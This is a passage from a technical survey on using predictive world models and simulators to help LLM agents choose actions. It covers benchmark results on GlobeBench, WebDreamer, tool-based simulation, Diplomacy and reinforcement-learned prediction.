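Qwen-AgentWorld-35B, the smaller of the Qwen Team's two simulators, came 15th with 14.46%. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, it scored within two points of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on AgentWorldBench. Most of its competitors on GlobeBench are newer, but the difference in scoring probably matters too. A single wrong value fails a reply on GlobeBench, but on AgentWorldBench the reply can still earn a good rating if it has the right format and plausible details.

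Qwen-AgentWorld fell furthest behind the general-purpose models on items that test whether the environment accepts or rejects an action. It solved 11 of the 112, while the median general-purpose model solved about 61. On side-effect propagation it solved 15 of 32, slightly above the median of 12.5, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Saban and colleagues didn't test the ordinary Qwen model it was trained from, so the results don't show whether the training helped or hurt. They also didn't test the larger Qwen-AgentWorld.

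The other simulator is the Digital World Model, which came 19th with 5.21%. It belongs to Patronus AI, which employs all four GlobeBench authors. In June 2026, Patronus AI's *Announcing our $50M Series B to Simulate the Entire World’s Intelligence* included a chart showing this model beating two frontier models in four of five domains. The chart draws on other tests, so it doesn't directly contradict the GlobeBench result, but the two give very different impressions of the model.

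A company that sells simulators benefits if general-purpose models look weak as simulators, which is a reason for caution. But its own model did poorly, so the company is unlikely to have designed the test to favour that model.

The response judge could be biased towards the winner, Astra, because both are OpenAI models. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, marks the answers that fixed checks can't settle. Saban and colleagues hid the name of the answering model from it. They also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, the fallback judge, favoured its own answers, and found no sign of this in 59 cases. Any bias would have had little effect on the voting audits, where the fixed checks can compare the reported numbers directly with the real ones.

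## Agents that consult a prediction before they act

GlobeBench scores predictions on their own, but an agent benefits from a prediction only if it leads to a better choice of action. The usual procedure has four steps. The agent proposes several actions, a model predicts the result of each, a scorer rates the predicted results against the goal, and a program carries out the action with the highest rating. In symbols,

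$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A_t} \text{score}\big(\hat{s}_{t+1}(a)\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the set of proposed actions and $\hat{s}_{t+1}(a)$ is the predicted result of action $a$. After observing the real result, the agent starts again. A reactive agent skips all this and takes its first choice.

A prediction can get many details wrong without doing harm, as long as the best action still scores highest, but a single error can make the agent reject that action.

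### An address change that would have worked

In an invented example, a customer bought the kettle in order 17 during a sale that has since ended, and now wants it sent to a new address. The agent first considers changing the address on the order, which the shop's software allows.

| Action | Predicted result | Score | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the address on order 17 | error: cannot edit an open order | 0 | address changed |
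| Cancel the order and place it again | same kettle, same price, new address | 1 | same kettle, higher price |
| Ask the warehouse for help | an answer tomorrow | 0.5 | an answer tomorrow |

The agent cancels the order, and the customer has to pay more. A reactive agent would have done better. Correcting only the second prediction would not have led the agent to the right action, because it would then have asked the warehouse.

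The error about the address change is also harder to discover. The agent sees the higher price after placing the new order, but it never tries to change the address, so it doesn't learn that the change would have worked.

### Looking one step ahead on the web

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, applied the procedure to websites, where an agent often can't undo actions such as submitting an order. Their system, WebDreamer, has GPT-4o propose actions and drop the irrelevant ones. A model then describes in a few sentences how each remaining action would change the page. GPT-4o rates the task after each predicted change as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the system averages several ratings. In one illustration, it compares clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box, and chooses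 "Electronics", whose ratings average 0.8.

Chae, Kim and colleagues developed a similar web agent at about the same time, in *Web Agents with World Models* (2025). According to Gu and colleagues, that work focused on training predictors for particular sites with small amounts of data.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that WebDreamer completed with different predictors. Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B after further training on 3.1 million recorded interactions with web pages.

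| Predictor | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reactive agent) | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.0 | 31.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

The agent scored four to five points higher with Dreamer-7B than with the untrained version on every benchmark, which suggests that better predictions lead to better choices. With the untrained version, it scored slightly lower than the reactive agent on two of the three benchmarks. These differences are small, since five points on Mind2Web-Live is only five tasks. But unlike the web experiment by Wu and colleagues, this comparison includes an agent without a predictor.

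On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer took two to three times as long per task as the reactive agent. Tree search, which tries actions in the real environment and backtracks, completed slightly more tasks (26.2%) than WebDreamer but took 9 to 12 times as long as the reactive agent. It also needs a website that it can reset.

WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one step ahead. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) offer a likely reason in *R-WoM*. They found that language models are good at recognizing the immediate next state but quickly get worse when they have to plan a full procedure. Their system retrieves software tutorials and bases its predictions on them.

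### Reading the records before predicting

Unlike most web pages, a company's records don't fit into a prompt, so the predictor in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* looks up what it needs in the real system, using tools that can read records but not change them. It is allowed up to six reads per action. It can also run Python code, for example to replace a word in a long document without writing out the whole text.

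The agent simulates several complete attempts at a task in this way, rates them, and carries out only the best one. The simulated actions don't change the actual records. If a simulated attempt cancels order 17, for example, the records still list the order as open, so the predictor has to keep track of the cancellation itself.

Reading step by step helps when one record determines which to read next. A customer's record may name an account, the account a policy, and the policy an exception that decides the outcome. Suppose there are $D$ such steps with $K$ possibilities at each. A predictor that follows the chain needs at most $D+1$ reads. One that has to choose all its reads in advance needs at least

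$$M \geq \left(1 - \delta - \frac{1}{\beta}\right) K^D$$

where $\delta$ is the error rate it may have and $\beta$ is the size of the missing fact in bits. With three steps, ten possibilities at each, an error rate of 10% and a fact of 20 bits, that is 850 reads instead of 4. This is a worst case, and there is no such gap if the action already names the relevant records.

The paper tests the method on customer service (τ-bench), everyday apps (AppWorld) and office software (OfficeBench). On average, the method's task completion rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of SIMIA, which puts a fixed selection of records into the prompt and predicts the reply in one go. It also beat the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model by 12 points. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, its single-step predictions were right 82.2% of the time on OfficeBench and 41.1% on AppWorld, compared with 5.9% and 6.9% for SIMIA.

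These comparisons show that it is a better simulator, but they don't show whether an agent should simulate before acting. The table lists the percentage of tasks completed with it and by acting directly. The last column is an upper limit because it assumes the agent can try all 16 attempts in the real environment.

| Model and benchmark | One real attempt | Best of 16 simulated attempts | Best of 16 real attempts |
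|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, τ-bench | 64.0 | 78.7 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.4, AppWorld | 72.0 | 65.3 | 93.7 |
| GPT-5.4, OfficeBench | 47.7 | 52.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, τ-bench | 67.7 | 78.7 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, AppWorld | 33.2 | 45.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, OfficeBench | 52.3 | 61.7 | 69.3 |

Simulation helped in five of the six cases. The exception was GPT-5.4 on AppWorld. It would have done better by acting without simulating first, although combining four predictions for every step raised its score to 77.8%. With only one simulated attempt, both models did worse than with one real attempt on every benchmark. The gains therefore come from choosing among many attempts, and prediction errors reduce them. Qwen fell short of the ceiling by 36 points on AppWorld and 8 on OfficeBench, which fits its lower prediction accuracy on AppWorld.

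The paper also tests a version that must choose all six reads in advance instead of one at a time. On the hardest AppWorld tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 38.0% with this version and 53.9% with the normal one. SIMIA completed 6.2%, so most of the gain over SIMIA doesn't depend on choosing the reads one at a time.

In seven of the eight task groups, the normal version leads by exactly the same number of tasks for GPT-5.4 as for Qwen, including leads of 21 and 41 tasks. Such a match is very unlikely by chance, and the paper doesn't explain it, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

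On 64 OfficeBench tasks, the method used about as many tokens as the other simulators, or fewer. It saves tokens by making each prediction in a separate context and passing on only the result. Without this separation, it used about nine times as many. The paper compares the method's token use only with that of other simulators. An agent that simulates 16 attempts must still use far more tokens than one that acts without simulating.

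### Choosing the most overrated move

Reading more records doesn't help if the outcome depends on decisions that other people haven't made yet. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when given every player's orders, but only 20.8% of the time when given one player's.

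An agent then considered up to ten moves per turn. A smaller Qwen model predicted the board after each move, and the agent took the move with the best predicted board. When the model was given the other players' orders, considering more moves helped the agent capture more territory, and with ten it did nearly as well as with the game's own rules engine. When the model was given only the agent's orders, considering more moves brought almost no actual gain, even though the predicted gain kept growing.

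Selection alone can produce this pattern. Suppose ten moves are equally good, and the predicted gain of each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of one supply center (the territories that players compete for). The move with the highest prediction is then overrated by about 1.5 centers on average, compared with about 1.0 when there are four moves. Offering more moves therefore raises the highest prediction even if no move is better than the others.

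Since the same procedure works with the rules engine, the fault must lie in the predictions. Players can't see each other's orders in advance, so the favourable result can't be achieved in a real game. Ni and colleagues recommend that agents plan for a range of responses from the other players. In the kettle example, the agent might likewise give the address change a 40% chance of success instead of ruling it out.

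### When the predictor is never wrong

An agent can also fail because it doesn't ask for a prediction or misuses the one it gets. To isolate these failures, an experiment needs a predictor that makes no mistakes. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, the predictor for the agent tasks was an exact copy of the environment, where an agent could try an action and see the result before acting for real.

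The agents were nine models that process images and text. They had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way through rooms, move objects with a robot arm and push boxes to target squares. The table shows how often each model asked for at least one prediction, and its average success rate with and without access to the predictor, in percent.

| Model | Asked at least once | Success without predictor | Success with predictor |
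|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8 | 47 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 18.1 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 | 27 | 22 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6 | 35 | 27 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.1 | 42 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.1 | 37 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53.2 | 40 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6 | 20 | 20 |

Six of the nine models did worse with access to a perfect predictor. The paper's summary describes losses of up to 5%, but Llama-4-Maverick lost eight points. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, by one and two points. GPT-5's largest gain was on the frozen lake task, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89%.

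Several models rarely consulted the predictor. This was even more common in a second set of tests, which used questions about pictures and a video generator as the predictor, and where GPT-5 never consulted it. Low use isn't the whole problem, however, since Llama-4-Maverick consulted the predictor in almost every agent task and its performance fell the most.

After asking for a prediction, agents often got stuck in loops or kept planning without making progress. The estimated rate of prediction misuse was about 15%, based on a classification done partly with GPT-4o. Agents also tended to ask for confirmation of a single guess instead of comparing several actions.

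When instructions required the agents to simulate before acting, average success fell on all four tasks, and it fell more than when simulation was optional. WebDreamer also consults its predictor at every step, yet it usually did better than a reactive agent. One likely reason is that WebDreamer's program always compares the candidate actions and takes the best, whereas these agents had to decide what to simulate and how to use the prediction. The models and tasks also differ, so this explanation is a guess.

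Part of the loss may come from the test's rules. In the printed procedure, each simulation uses one of the agent's limited steps, leaving fewer for acting. Agents in the paper also succeeded less often when they asked for more predictions, but harder tasks may have prompted more requests. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use predictions better.

The failure to ask isn't limited to simulations, since the agents in World of Workflows also made few checks for hidden changes.

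### Learning to predict without looking ahead

Training a model to predict the effects of actions can also improve how it acts, even if it never requests a prediction before acting. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) tests this on ALFWorld, the household game, and τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks. A small model first attempts the tasks, producing a record of its actions and the environment's replies. Reinforcement learning then trains it to predict those replies, and afterwards it acts as an ordinary reactive agent.

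To reward a prediction, the method uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With $E$ for this model, $\hat{s}$ for the predicted reply and $s$ for the real one, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{s}), E(s)\big) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is 0.2 for ALFWorld and 0.4 for the customers' replies in τ²-Bench, which are harder to predict. For tool replies in τ²-Bench, the reward instead measures how much of the wording matches. The model only has to predict which fields a record contains, such as a name and a customer number, not their values. The test therefore provides little evidence of whether the model can predict changes in the database.

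A prediction can be close in meaning to the real outcome and still be wrong about something the task depends on. In one example, an agent has to find a knife, and the model predicts a countertop with a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The 12 objects on the real countertop include a spoon, two forks and two butter knives, but not the kind of knife the agent needs. Human annotators therefore also judged 100 predictions per model and benchmark, and accepted only those that got everything important for the task right.

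| Measure, in percent | ALFWorld, before | ALFWorld, after | τ²-Bench, before | τ²-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions accepted by the reward | 16.8 | 76.2 | 18.9 | 73.8 |
| Predictions accepted by annotators | 11 | 67 | 13 | 61 |
| Tasks completed | 13.0 | 32.6 | 31.9 | 38.8 |

Prediction improved by about 50 points or more on every measure, and task success rose by 20 points on ALFWorld and 7 on τ²-Bench. A control model trained on the same data, but rewarded only for correct formatting, reached 15.1% on ALFWorld and 32.2% on τ²-Bench. The gains therefore come from learning to predict, not merely from more practice with the format. The Qwen Team's similar experiment had no such control.

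Much of the benefit may come from knowing which actions the environment accepts. Invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8% on τ²-Bench, and the share of invalid or inefficient actions fell from 59.3% to 39.5% on ALFWorld.

The way a model learns to predict also affects its task success. Supervised training to copy the environment's real replies word for word, without reasoning first, lowered success on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 2.8%. Reinforcement learning on the tasks themselves then raised it to 80.4%, about the same as the 81.0% the original model reached with the same task training. Success reached 87.9% when the task training followed reinforcement learning on predictions.

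Better prediction doesn't always lead to better action. The weaker Qwen2.5-7B gained little on τ²-Bench from training to predict replies, while two stronger Qwen models improved substantially. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3-8B's score rose only from 3.1% to 5.6%, although its rate of tool-call errors fell by ten points. The paper attributes the low score to the model's limited ability to understand and write complex code, which training to predict replies can't replace.

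Ni and colleagues found a similar benefit in Diplomacy, even though choosing moves by their predicted results had barely helped there. They trained an agent to imitate the orders from 1,000 successful games. The agent's goal was to keep at least as many supply centers as it started with. It met this goal in 47.5% of test games when it was trained from an ordinary Qwen model, and in 59.5% when it was trained from one that had already learned to predict the next board. The second model's training included 320,000 extra game transitions, so some of the improvement may come from greater familiarity with the game and its notation.
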